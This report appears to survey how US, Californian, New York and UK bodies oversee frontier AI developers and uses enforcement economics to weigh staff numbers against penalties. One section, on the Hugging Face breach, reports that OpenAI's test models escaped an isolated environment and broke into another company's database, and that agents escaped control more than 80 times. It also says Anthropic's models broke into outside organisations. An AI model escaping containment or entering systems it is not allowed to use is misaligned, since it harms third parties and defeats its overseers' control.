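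The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is the federal body that comes closest to ordinary enforcement. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company that summer. The number of FTC staff assigned to it is not public. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is responsible for both investigating these companies and promoting their industry's lead.

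### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first law on frontier AI in the United States. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

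Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework.

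Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A break-in that exposes data without injuring anybody may therefore not have to be reported. Legislators also allowed developers to withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only inside the company. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of these assessments.

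It is unclear how many people at California's Office of Emergency Services read the incident reports. The governor's budget gives the office 1,914 positions for 2026–27, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). But 641 of these handle grants and special programmes and another 533 work in emergency management, so the total gives almost no idea of how many deal with AI. At least one specialist has joined. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists a co-author from the University of Oxford who now works at the office. According to the report, how the state sorts incident reports is one of the choices that will shape the law's effect for years, and California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

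California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in late 2025 that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His lawyers can also use the state's general consumer, privacy and competition laws, which give them far more grounds for enforcement than SB 53 does.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the state. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. This would be the first American public office created specifically to oversee frontier developers. Reports on the law give no reliable figure for its planned staff or funding. Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to hire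 independent auditors.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISSI with far more money. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI's annual allocation is about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, while Transformer puts the UK's funding at almost six times CAISSI's. The ratios are compatible because Transformer's seems to include the American loan, and both imply a UK budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, which would mean at least 90 to 130 people if CAISSI has between 29 and 43.

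The UK institute's funding has produced results. Two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found in their published documentation for GPT-5.6 and for the Mythos and Fable models, respectively. This comparison may understate CAISI's findings, since its agreements allow for classified testing, and a weakness found there might never appear in a company's public documents.

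The UK institute has no regulatory powers either. It could not impose a penalty if a developer refused to let it test a model, or released the model without fixing a fault that the institute had found. Its influence comes from connections through which its findings reach people who do have powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security.

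### The response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), the models found a way out and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July.

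The first official responses were hearings and letters. Obernolte raised the breach with Kratsios the next day, as an argument for giving CAISI more money. In August a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI demanding answers, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) set out the states' view that the company had failed to test its technology responsibly. The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI formal requests for information that month. Members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. CAISI, which has more technical knowledge of these models than any of the states, "kept a low profile", according to the Associated Press.

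Bonta went further than officials in the other states. By early September he had opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. In 2025 he had approved the company's corporate restructuring in exchange for a binding security agreement that included an internal committee to review each model. He was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In October his office subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November, 118 days after the company's announcement, he sued it.

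IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim depends on the new AI law. Some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

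Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, the penalty would be $3.5 million, and if it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could be much larger. Bonta has also asked the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits earned through the alleged misconduct, which could matter more to the company than the fines.

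OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. His complaint has some merit, since Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations. But a prosecutor with a small team has to start with one company, and the one behind the largest known incident is an obvious choice.

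Other parts of government responded to the summer's incidents with new policy. Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to write AI safety plans in September, and in November a panel he had convened recommended faster incident reports and a power to shut down dangerous systems. The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force also followed the incidents.

### Too few staff or too few powers?

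California's record supports the claim that a regulator with few enforcement staff acts only after harm. Attorney General Bonta began investigating xAI in January 2026 and within days ordered the company to stop the spread of sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). People were already using Grok to make those images. He investigated OpenAI after the break-in. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT has done to children and other users.

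The federal record fits the claim less well. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models before the public knew of any harm from them, and a small group of senior officials made that decision. CAISI is tiny but examines models before release. If Axios is right about the timing, the FTC's inquiry also began before OpenAI disclosed anything.

Legal powers explain these differences better than staff numbers do. CAISSI and the UK institute do similar work, and neither can compel a developer to act. The UK institute has three times CAISSI's staff and seems to find more faults, but it has punished nobody, and hiring another hundred testers would not give it the power to. The export-control officials needed very few people because a single order was enough to make Anthropic suspend access. Their case also shows the weakness of acting with so little technical support. The government lifted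 the restriction within weeks, through private negotiation, and outsiders never learned what Anthropic had to fix, if anything.

A lack of powers does not explain California's timing, because since January 2026 Bonta has been able to penalise a large developer for a missing or misleading safety framework without waiting for an accident. Only a handful of companies must publish one, so a few lawyers and an engineer could read them all. Coverage of his office's AI cases mentions no penalty under SB 53. His staff may have been too busy, found nothing wrong in the frameworks, or thought a dispute over paperwork less important than Grok. The law also encourages waiting, since it relies on companies to report their own incidents.

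Politics also affects oversight, and hiring more staff would not change that. The White House removed CAISI's director and stopped its publications. Obernolte's bill would make such interference harder by writing the centre's role into law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Federal scrutiny may therefore increase in 2027 even if no agency hires anyone.

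| Body | Staff working on AI developers | Powers | Conduct up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Perhaps 29 to 43, estimated from its budget | Tests models by agreement; cannot compel or punish | More than 40 evaluations by May; stopped publishing in June |
| Commerce Department export controls (US) | Unknown | Can restrict access to models | Restricted Anthropic's models in June, then relented within weeks |
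| White House accord and Super Intelligence Force (US) | Unknown | None under the accord, which is voluntary | No monitoring plan announced by November |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Unknown | Can act against unfair or deceptive practices | Confirmed an inquiry into several developers in September |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Unknown; 1,914 posts for all its work | Receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries | Began collecting reports under SB 53 |
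| Attorney General (California) | Unknown; planned to hire an AI expert and technologists | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53; general consumer and nuisance law | Acted against xAI in January; sued OpenAI in November |
| RAISE Act office (New York) | Unknown | Will oversee the largest developers from January 2027 | Not yet enforcing |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Perhaps 90 to 130 or more, estimated from CAISSI's size | Tests models by agreement; cannot compel or punish | Found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |

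## How the number of inspectors sets the chance of being caught

Most AI oversight bodies do not publish how many of their staff oversee AI developers. Those numbers matter more the more strongly headcount affects a firm's chance of being caught. Economists have studied this effect since the 1960s, and in their simplest approach it can be estimated with multiplication alone.

### Coverage and the expected penalty

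Coverage is the share of firms that a regulator examines in a given period. For one year:

coverage = (inspectors × hours each spends on inspections) ÷ (hours per inspection × number of firms)

An inspection worries a firm only if it could lead to a penalty, so the next step is:

expected penalty = coverage × chance that an inspection finds the fault × chance that a found fault leads to a sanction × size of the sanction

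*Certainty of Punishment* summarises the standard economic model of enforcement, in which a firm breaks a rule when its expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The example below applies this model to a regulator with 36 inspectors, Stan's count for the EU AI Office's model evaluation unit. All the other inputs are invented.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 36 | Reported for July 2026 |
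| Hours each spends on inspections per year | 1,000 | Invented |
| Hours per inspection | 6,000 | Invented |
| Providers | 12 | Invented |
| Chance that an inspection finds an existing fault | 40% | Invented |
| Chance that a found fault leads to a fine | 50% | Invented |
| Fine | €50 million | Invented |
| Provider's yearly saving from not complying | €8 million | Invented |

The inspectors have 36,000 hours, enough for six inspections a year, so they cover half the providers. A provider with a fault has a 10% chance of a fine in any year (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), and its expected penalty is €5 million. That is less than the €8 million it saves by not fixing the fault, so it doesn't fix it.

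| | Coverage | Expected penalty | Faults found per year if all 12 providers have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 inspectors, €50 million fine | 50% | €5 million | 2.4 |
| 72 inspectors, €50 million fine | 100% | €10 million | 4.8 |
| 36 inspectors, €100 million fine | 50% | €10 million | 2.4 |
| 72 inspectors, €100 million fine | 100% | €20 million | 4.8 |

Doubling the staff and doubling the fine raise the expected penalty by the same amount, and either would persuade the provider to comply. But only extra inspectors find more faults. Officials can order a firm to correct the faults they find, so inspectors do some good even among firms that no fine would deter.

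Adding inspectors eventually brings diminishing returns. With 72 inspectors, the regulator already visits every provider once a year. If it doubled its staff again and visited each provider twice a year, the chance of finding a fault would rise from 40% to 64%, not 80%, assuming the two visits were independent.

The hours per inspection matter as much as the headcount. If each inspection took 12,000 hours, 36 people would cover only a quarter of the providers, and each inspection would have to find 80% of faults, twice as many as before, to keep the expected penalty the same.

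### Replacing inspectors with fines

If a larger fine deters offences as well as more inspectors would, and costs the government almost nothing, a government might hire very few inspectors and set very large fines. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker worked out when this would be sensible. He added up the harm that offences do to society and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. Fines cost society roughly nothing because the offender's loss is someone else's gain.

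If offenders care only about the average penalty, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and reduces the cost of policing. The same is true of each further halving, so the cheapest policy is a very large fine with a chance of conviction close to zero. If offenders dislike risk, the case for this policy is stronger, because a rare, large fine deters them more than a frequent, small one with the same average.

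In the example, a regulator with 36 inspectors needs a fine above €80 million to make complying worthwhile. With one inspector, it could complete one inspection every six years, so a provider with a fault would have a 1 in 360 chance of a fine each year. The fine would then have to be about €2.9 billion.

Becker did not recommend this in every case. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. He cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that suggested most offenders were like this. He also thought judges and juries might refuse to convict if the punishment was very harsh. In the example, if doubling the fine halved the chance that officials would impose it, the regulator would gain nothing.

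Lawmakers usually cap fines on companies. Under the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover, a provider with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined at most €150 million. To make complying worthwhile in this example, the regulator would have to cover at least 27% of providers a year, so the cap means it needs at least 20 inspectors. California's cap of $1 million per violation is so far below the hypothetical saving that SB 53's penalty alone could not deter a single violation, however many inspectors there were.

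Some violations are also very hard to find. If an inspection had only a 5% chance of finding a violation, a regulator with 36 inspectors would need a fine of €640 million to deter it. The regulator would then probably do better to improve its inspections than to ask lawmakers for a larger fine.

The fine needed to deter a firm may also be more than the firm can pay. In Becker's analysis, when the regulator catches every offender, the right fine equals the harm plus the cost of catching the offender. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to be about ten times as large. A fault that does €1 billion of harm would then call for a fine of more than €10 billion. A company worth €2 billion can lose at most €2 billion, so its expected penalty is at most €200 million, a fifth of the harm.

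### The inspection game

Inspectors respond to what firms do, whereas Becker treated the chance of being caught as something the government sets. If every firm complies, inspections seem like a waste of time, so officials do fewer of them. Firms notice, and some stop complying. Tsebelis, in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), modelled this as a game between the police and drivers who may speed, and argued that it also describes regulators and firms. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent as if they didn't respond to what you do.

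A simple version has four quantities. *S* is what a firm saves by violating, *F* is the fine, *K* is what an inspection costs the regulator, and *V* is what catching a violation is worth to the regulator. If an inspected firm is violating, the inspection always finds the violation and the regulator fines the firm.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm violates** | Firm gets *S* − *F*; regulator gets *V* − *K* | Firm gets *S*; regulator gets 0 |
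| **Firm complies** | Firm gets 0; regulator loses *K* | Both get 0 |

If *F* is greater than *S* and *V* is greater than *K*, no cell in the table is stable, because one side always wants to change its choice. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The regulator inspects with probability *q*, and the firm violates with probability *p*, which can also represent the share of firms that violate.

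A firm gains *S* − *qF* on average by violating and nothing by complying, so it is indifferent when *q* = *S*/*F*. If the regulator inspected more often than that, every firm would comply, and if it inspected less often, every firm would violate. The regulator gains *pV* − *K* on average by inspecting and nothing by not inspecting, so it is indifferent when *p* = *K*/*V*. Tsebelis used eight general payoffs instead of these four quantities, and his equations reduce to the same two fractions.

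If a firm saves €8 million by violating, the fine is €40 million, an inspection costs the regulator €1 million and catching a violation is worth €4 million to it, the regulator inspects 20% of the time and 25% of firms violate. Doubling the fine cuts inspections to 10%, but 25% of firms still violate, because the fine does not appear in the formula for the violation rate, *p*. Subsidising compliance lowers the saving, *S*, which also reduces inspections but does not change the violation rate. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate to 12.5%, while inspections stay at 20%.

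In this game, heavier fines still reduce the number of staff needed, as Becker said, but the benefit is fewer inspections, not fewer violations. Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty probably reduces violations at first, until the police notice and enforce less.

He also showed that the result does not require perfectly rational players. The same equilibrium emerges if both sides repeat whatever worked better last time, or if the police plan ahead and the drivers do not. The result does depend on the regulator being free to inspect less. If a law required officials to inspect a quarter of firms every year, inspections would always exceed the 20% threshold and every firm would comply. The result also depends on officials valuing a catch equally whatever the fine. If a larger fine brings them more public credit, *V* rises with *F* and a heavier fine does reduce violations. If they are uneasy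 about ruining a company, *V* falls as *F* rises and a heavier fine increases violations.

Tsebelis offered thin evidence for the theory. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. Poor data would produce the same finding even if penalties did deter crime. The studies Becker cited had found that a higher chance of conviction and more severe punishment both reduced crime.

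A regulator with very few staff may not be able to reach the equilibrium. Nine inspectors with the workload from the first example could examine 12.5% of providers a year. With a €40 million fine, firms need to expect a 20% chance of inspection before they comply, so all of them violate. Doubling the fine lowers that threshold to 10%, which nine inspectors can manage, and violations fall from 100% to 25%. A heavier fine can therefore reduce violations when a regulator is short of staff, but it has no lasting effect once the regulator has enough. After that, adding inspectors reduces violations only if the regulator has to give up less important work for each inspection, for instance because a larger staff has fewer urgent tasks to drop.

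### Swamping

When the number of staff is fixed, one firm's chance of being caught often depends on what other firms do, which the calculations so far have left out. Kleiman, in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), gave an example with two people, Al and Bob, who can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty. The enforcer can punish only one person per round. If only one of them violates, he is certain to pay $15, so complying is cheaper. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to pay $7.50, so violating is cheaper. Each therefore wants to do what the other does. If Al moves first, he knows that Bob will copy him, so both violate and the enforcer punishes one of them. If the enforcer could punish both, neither would violate, and he would not have to punish anyone.

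The same thing can happen with twelve AI providers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each contested case occupies twelve staff for a year, so a staff of 36 can pursue three a year. The fine is €20 million, complying costs €8 million, and the regulator knows who is violating the rules but has to choose whom to pursue.

If one provider violates, it is certain to be fined and would have been better off complying. If seven violate, each has a three in seven chance of a fine and an expected fine of €8.6 million, which is still more than the cost of complying. If eight violate, the expected fine falls to €7.5 million, and violating becomes cheaper than complying. If all twelve violate, it falls to €5 million. The same 36 people can therefore end up overseeing an industry where every provider complies or one where none does, depending on how many violate at the start.

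Kleiman and Kilmer, in *The dynamics of deterrence* (2009), call the shift from one state to the other "tipping". Bond and Hagerty, in *Preventing crime waves* (2009), similarly found that several equilibria arise naturally when authorities set their enforcement resources in advance and cannot expand them later.

Temporary extra staff can have a lasting effect. With 60 people, the regulator could pursue five cases, and each of twelve violators would expect to pay €8.3 million. Complying would be cheaper for all of them, and once they had complied, the regulator could go back to 36 people without losing control, as long as fewer than eight providers started violating at once. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) similarly concluded in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* that enforcement against an illegal market has more effect before the market has grown. This supports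 the case for the AI Office acting firmly in its first months.

A regulator that cannot hire more inspectors can publish the order in which it will pursue violators. Suppose an enforcer can punish only one of two people, Al and Bob, and announces that he will punish Al first. Al complies, and Bob then complies too because he would be the only violator. With three cases a year, the regulator could rank the twelve providers and promise to pursue the highest-ranked violators. The top three would comply, the next three would then be first in line for enforcement, and so on. Kleiman's report for the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, argues that concentrating on some offenders, with a clear statement of what officials will not tolerate, works far better than spreading enforcement evenly. Its practical examples were a probation scheme and a crackdown on drug dealing, which involved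 individuals rather than companies with lawyers.

The list can fail if some firms are unable to comply. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) examines a ranked list for tax collection when some taxpayers cannot pay their debts. Collectors still have to spend time on them, which weakens the threat to people further down the list. To collect from everyone who can pay, the government must be able to pursue a larger share of taxpayers than the share who cannot. If a third of providers could not comply, for example because they had lost their training records, a regulator able to pursue only a quarter of them would lose control of the bottom quarter of its list. The result is exact only for large numbers of taxpayers, so it is a rough guide for twelve firms.

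### Watching past violators more closely

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the penalties it did impose were small compared with the cost of complying. Many firms still complied. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington. He proposed in 1988 that firms comply because regulators inspect those with a bad record more often, so a firm caught violating risks years of closer attention as well as a fine.

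Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, assigned values to the parameters of Harrington's model for a laboratory experiment. Firms in group 1 have a 20% chance of inspection per period and a fine of 50 if caught violating. In group 2 the chance is 50% and the fine is 300. A firm caught violating in group 1 moves to group 2. If an inspector finds a group 2 firm complying, the firm has a 90% chance of returning to group 1. Complying costs 200 per period in either group.

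In group 2 the expected fine is 150, so a firm that thought only about the present would violate and save 50. But complying gives it a 45% chance of returning to group 1, where it can violate at an expected fine of only 10. If there is a 90% chance that the arrangement lasts another period, the chance to return is worth about 112, so the firm complies. Economists call this leverage. If the chance of returning to group 1 falls to 10%, leverage disappears and the firm never complies.

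Oddly, firms cheat while they are in the "good" group and comply while they are in the "bad" one, group 2. Each firm spends about 31% of its time in group 2, so about 31% of firms comply at any moment, while the regulator inspects 29% of all firms each period. If the regulator inspected at random at the same rate, no firm would comply, even with the higher fine, because the expected fine would be 88.

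Targeting lets a small staff get some compliance where random inspection would get none, but the gain is modest. With twelve firms, it means between three and four inspections per period and, on average, between three and four firms complying. The regulator could do better without more staff by inspecting the same five firms about two thirds of the time and ignoring the other seven, because the expected fine for the five would just exceed the cost of complying. Cason and Gangadharan did not choose their numbers to make the scheme efficient, and with better settings Harrington's groups do beat a fixed list, though not by much.

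People also responded less sharply than the theory implies. In an experiment by Cason and Gangadharan, 114 Purdue University students played the part of firms. Under the settings above, they complied 63% of the time in group 2, where the theory predicts 100%, and 11% of the time in group 1, where it predicts none. Violations still rose with the cost of complying and fell when it was easier to return to group 1, as expected.

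Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, pointed out that Harrington had assumed that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and that his results may not hold otherwise. Shimshack and Ward (2018) questioned whether regulators should target frequent violators. They found that under the US Clean Water Act, an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at firms that seldom violate. This is mainly because threatening those firms costs regulators less, since they seldom have to carry out the threat, and not because the firms are much more afraid of punishment.

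*Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the paradox. A regulator that deals with the same firm on several matters can tolerate a violation on one to win compliance on another. Seemingly weak enforcement may then be part of a bargain, so counting penalties would underestimate what the regulator achieves.

### How well the models fit AI developers

A regulator that oversees only a few developers can achieve high coverage without a large staff. Even with the invented workload above, 36 people could inspect five frontier developers every year. A bigger problem is that inspections may miss faults. Cason and Gangadharan's model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a firm complies, but an official who tests an AI model may miss a dangerous ability.

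Becker's idea that larger fines can substitute for more inspectors suits frontier AI badly. Few developers could pay for the damage from the worst catastrophes that SB 53 covers, and a fine comes after the harm. For these risks, inspectors are more useful for finding faults before release than for deterring violations.

Tsebelis's game only partly fits AI oversight. Firms in the game do not know when officials will inspect them, but developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice report to the AI Office on each model, whether or not anyone suspects them. Inspecting a compliant firm is wasted effort in the game, but a new regulator may find it useful because its staff learn how developers test their models. If that knowledge is worth as much as the inspection costs, officials have no reason to inspect less when firms comply, and in the game every firm then complies.

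Swamping is a more realistic danger. A contested case against a company with many lawyers could occupy much of a small staff, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gave officials two major cases at once. If a regulator could pursue only one such case at a time, then under the invented costs above, three violators among five developers would be enough to make violating cheaper than complying for all five. The regulator could easily publish the order in which it would pursue five companies, but the company at the top would probably complain of being singled out, as OpenAI did in California.

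Harrington's model requires a record of past inspections, which new oversight bodies do not have. It also leaves most firms violating most of the time, which may be tolerable for minor pollution but not for rules meant to prevent catastrophes. His idea that scrutiny is itself a penalty is more useful, because lawmakers cap fines but usually not the number of questions an official may ask. A developer racing to release its next model might pay more to avoid a three-month delay than a fine. But the threat of scrutiny works only if the regulator has enough staff to read the answers.

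## Cooperation and penalties: what each achieves

An official who finds a firm breaking a rule can help it comply or punish it. As Ayres and Braithwaite observed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), most regulators at the time preferred persuasion, while most scholars of regulation preferred tough sanctions. The scholars suspected regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The regulators thought the scholars did not know how to get results. By then, both sides increasingly believed that the best agencies combined the two approaches, so the debate shifted to when officials should use each.

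### The case for each

Firms usually know more about their own operations than the officials who write the rules. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz describes a California manufacturer whose metal-rolling process gave off hydrocarbons. The law required a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The company convinced the local air pollution agency to let it switch to a thicker oil instead, which cut emissions more than a scrubber would have and saved the company millions of dollars. Scholz also thinks firms are more likely to tell officials about hazards that no rule yet covers if they expect help with the problem.

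Punishing first can make firms less willing to comply. Braithwaite interviewed executives and watched inspections, most recently in nursing homes. Some managers took expensive steps to comply even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, saying it was the law or was best for the residents. Managers like these felt insulted and lost motivation when inspectors treated them as cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite add that companies that expect punishment share methods of legal resistance and look for loopholes, which officials then try to close with more and more specific rules. Prosecution is also slow, and a mining inspectorate that takes every fault to court has less time to visit mines.

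The case for deterrence is that firms ignore advice if nothing happens to those that reject it. Many of the workplace safety inspectors whom Bardach and Kagan interviewed remembered at least one company that had won their trust and then taken advantage of their casual inspections. Chester Bowles, drawing on his time at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, suggested that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always try to break it, and the other 75% would obey only if the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These figures were one official's impressions, but they would explain why even well-behaved firms need to see someone punished. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about environmental law, wanted to keep deterrence as the basis of enforcement and add more help with compliance.

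### Scholz's repeated game

Scholz used two California pollution cases to explain why cooperation is hard to start and how it can last. In one, the firm and the agency worked together, while in the other they fought for years over a similar rule, and the firm eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. He estimated the outcomes of both cases, then made up figures for what would happen if one side cooperated and the other took advantage.

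| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | Firm pays $2 million a year; emissions fall by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| **Firm evades** | Firm pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

If the two sides meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does. The agency cuts emissions by another 25 tons by enforcing every rule, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency enforces every rule, which costs the firm $3 million and cuts emissions by 75 tons. Cooperation would have been better for both, costing the firm $2 million and cutting emissions by 100 tons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

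The result changes if they deal with each other every year and the agency plays "tit for tat". The agency starts out flexible, enforces every rule in the year after the firm evades, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies. Let *w* be the weight the firm gives to next year's costs compared with this year's, so that *w* = 0.8 means a dollar next year counts as 80 cents now. The firm's total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

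- if it always complies: 2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2 / (1 − *w*)
- if it always evades: 1 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 1 + 3*w* / (1 − *w*)

Complying every year is cheaper than evading every year or every other year when *w* is above 0.5. Scholz put *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial corporation, whose capital cost it around 20% a year. At that value, the firm's total cost is $10 million if it always complies, $13 million if it always evades, and about $11.7 million if it evades every other year, so it complies out of self-interest, even without goodwill towards the agency.

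The firm can retaliate too. If it pays for the new oil and the agency then demands the scrubber as well, the firm can go back to evasion and lawsuits, so officials have a reason to keep their side of the bargain.

Small changes in costs can have large effects. In a second example, where *w* had to exceed 0.67, letting cooperative firms save 10% of their costs lowered the threshold to 0.23. Lighter sanctions for firms that complied had a similar effect. A heavier penalty for all firms did not change the threshold, because the gap between good and bad treatment stayed the same.

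Closer monitoring of cooperative firms had the opposite effect. Being left alone is part of what a firm gets in return for cooperating, so when the agency became better at extracting compliance from firms that were already cooperating, the threshold rose to 0.92, which the average corporation would not meet.

The game relies on two conditions that a real regulator can't take for granted. Each side has to learn by the end of the year what the other has done, and the firm has to care about the following year, which a firm close to bankruptcy may not.

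### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite built on Scholz's game but let officials choose among more than two options. Braithwaite's interviews gave them another reason to start with persuasion. The interviews had convinced him that the same manager could think mainly about profit one month and duty the next, so officials cannot reliably sort firms into good and bad beforehand. Persuasion keeps managers acting mainly from duty, and the threat of punishment restrains them when they think mainly about profit.

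The pyramid shows how often officials should expect to use each sanction, with persuasion at the wide base and the loss of the firm's licence at the tip. Providers of AI models do not need a licence in the EU, but the AI Act has rough equivalents for most of the levels.

| Level | Sanction in the pyramid | Nearest power over GPAI providers under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | Persuasion | Informal talks and structured dialogue |
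| 2 | Warning letter | Formal request for information |
| 3 | Civil penalty | Fine |
| 4 | Criminal penalty | None |
| 5 | Suspension of licence | Restriction of the model |
| 6 (tip) | Loss of licence | Withdrawal or recall of the model |

Officials take harsher measures if the firm keeps refusing to comply, and return to milder ones once it has put things right. Easing off is as important as escalating, because a firm that expects the same harsh treatment whatever it does has no reason to reform.

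A second pyramid applies to how a government regulates a whole industry. At the bottom, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the government can move up to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, officials approve them, and the state punishes the company for breaking them. Detailed government rules are higher still. California's SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation because the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, though no official has to approve the framework first.

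The enforcement pyramid depends on a credible threat of severe sanctions at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe an agency's strongest sanction is, the more firms it can persuade and the less often it has to punish. The middle levels matter too, because if an agency can only send letters or close a firm down, few firms will believe that it would close them over a late report.

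### Tests of styles and penalties

Regulators rarely seem to follow the enforcement pyramid. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker surveyed Australian firms about how the regulator had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had responded. They found little sign of officials playing tit for tat. Where officials did, there was a small amount of evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes changed. Nielsen and Parker also tested a version of responsive regulation based on restorative justice, which relies on dialogue about putting things right. This was associated with better attitudes but not with better behaviour.

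In related work on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that fear of the regulator had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw the regulator as both strong and fair had better attitudes and managed compliance better, but only a minority saw it that way. This supports the pyramid, though the cause may run the other way, since a firm that already complies has less to quarrel about and is more likely to find the regulator fair.

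May and Winter (1999), in *Regulatory enforcement and compliance*, studied how Danish municipalities enforced environmental rules on farms. The agencies' choices affected compliance more than the styles of individual inspectors did. Compliance improved when agencies inspected more often, concentrated on the most important items, and used third parties to reach farmers. Tougher enforcement helped up to a point, after which the threat of coercion could backfire. A gentle approach was also risky, since May and Winter found evidence that farming organisations had captured the enforcement process.

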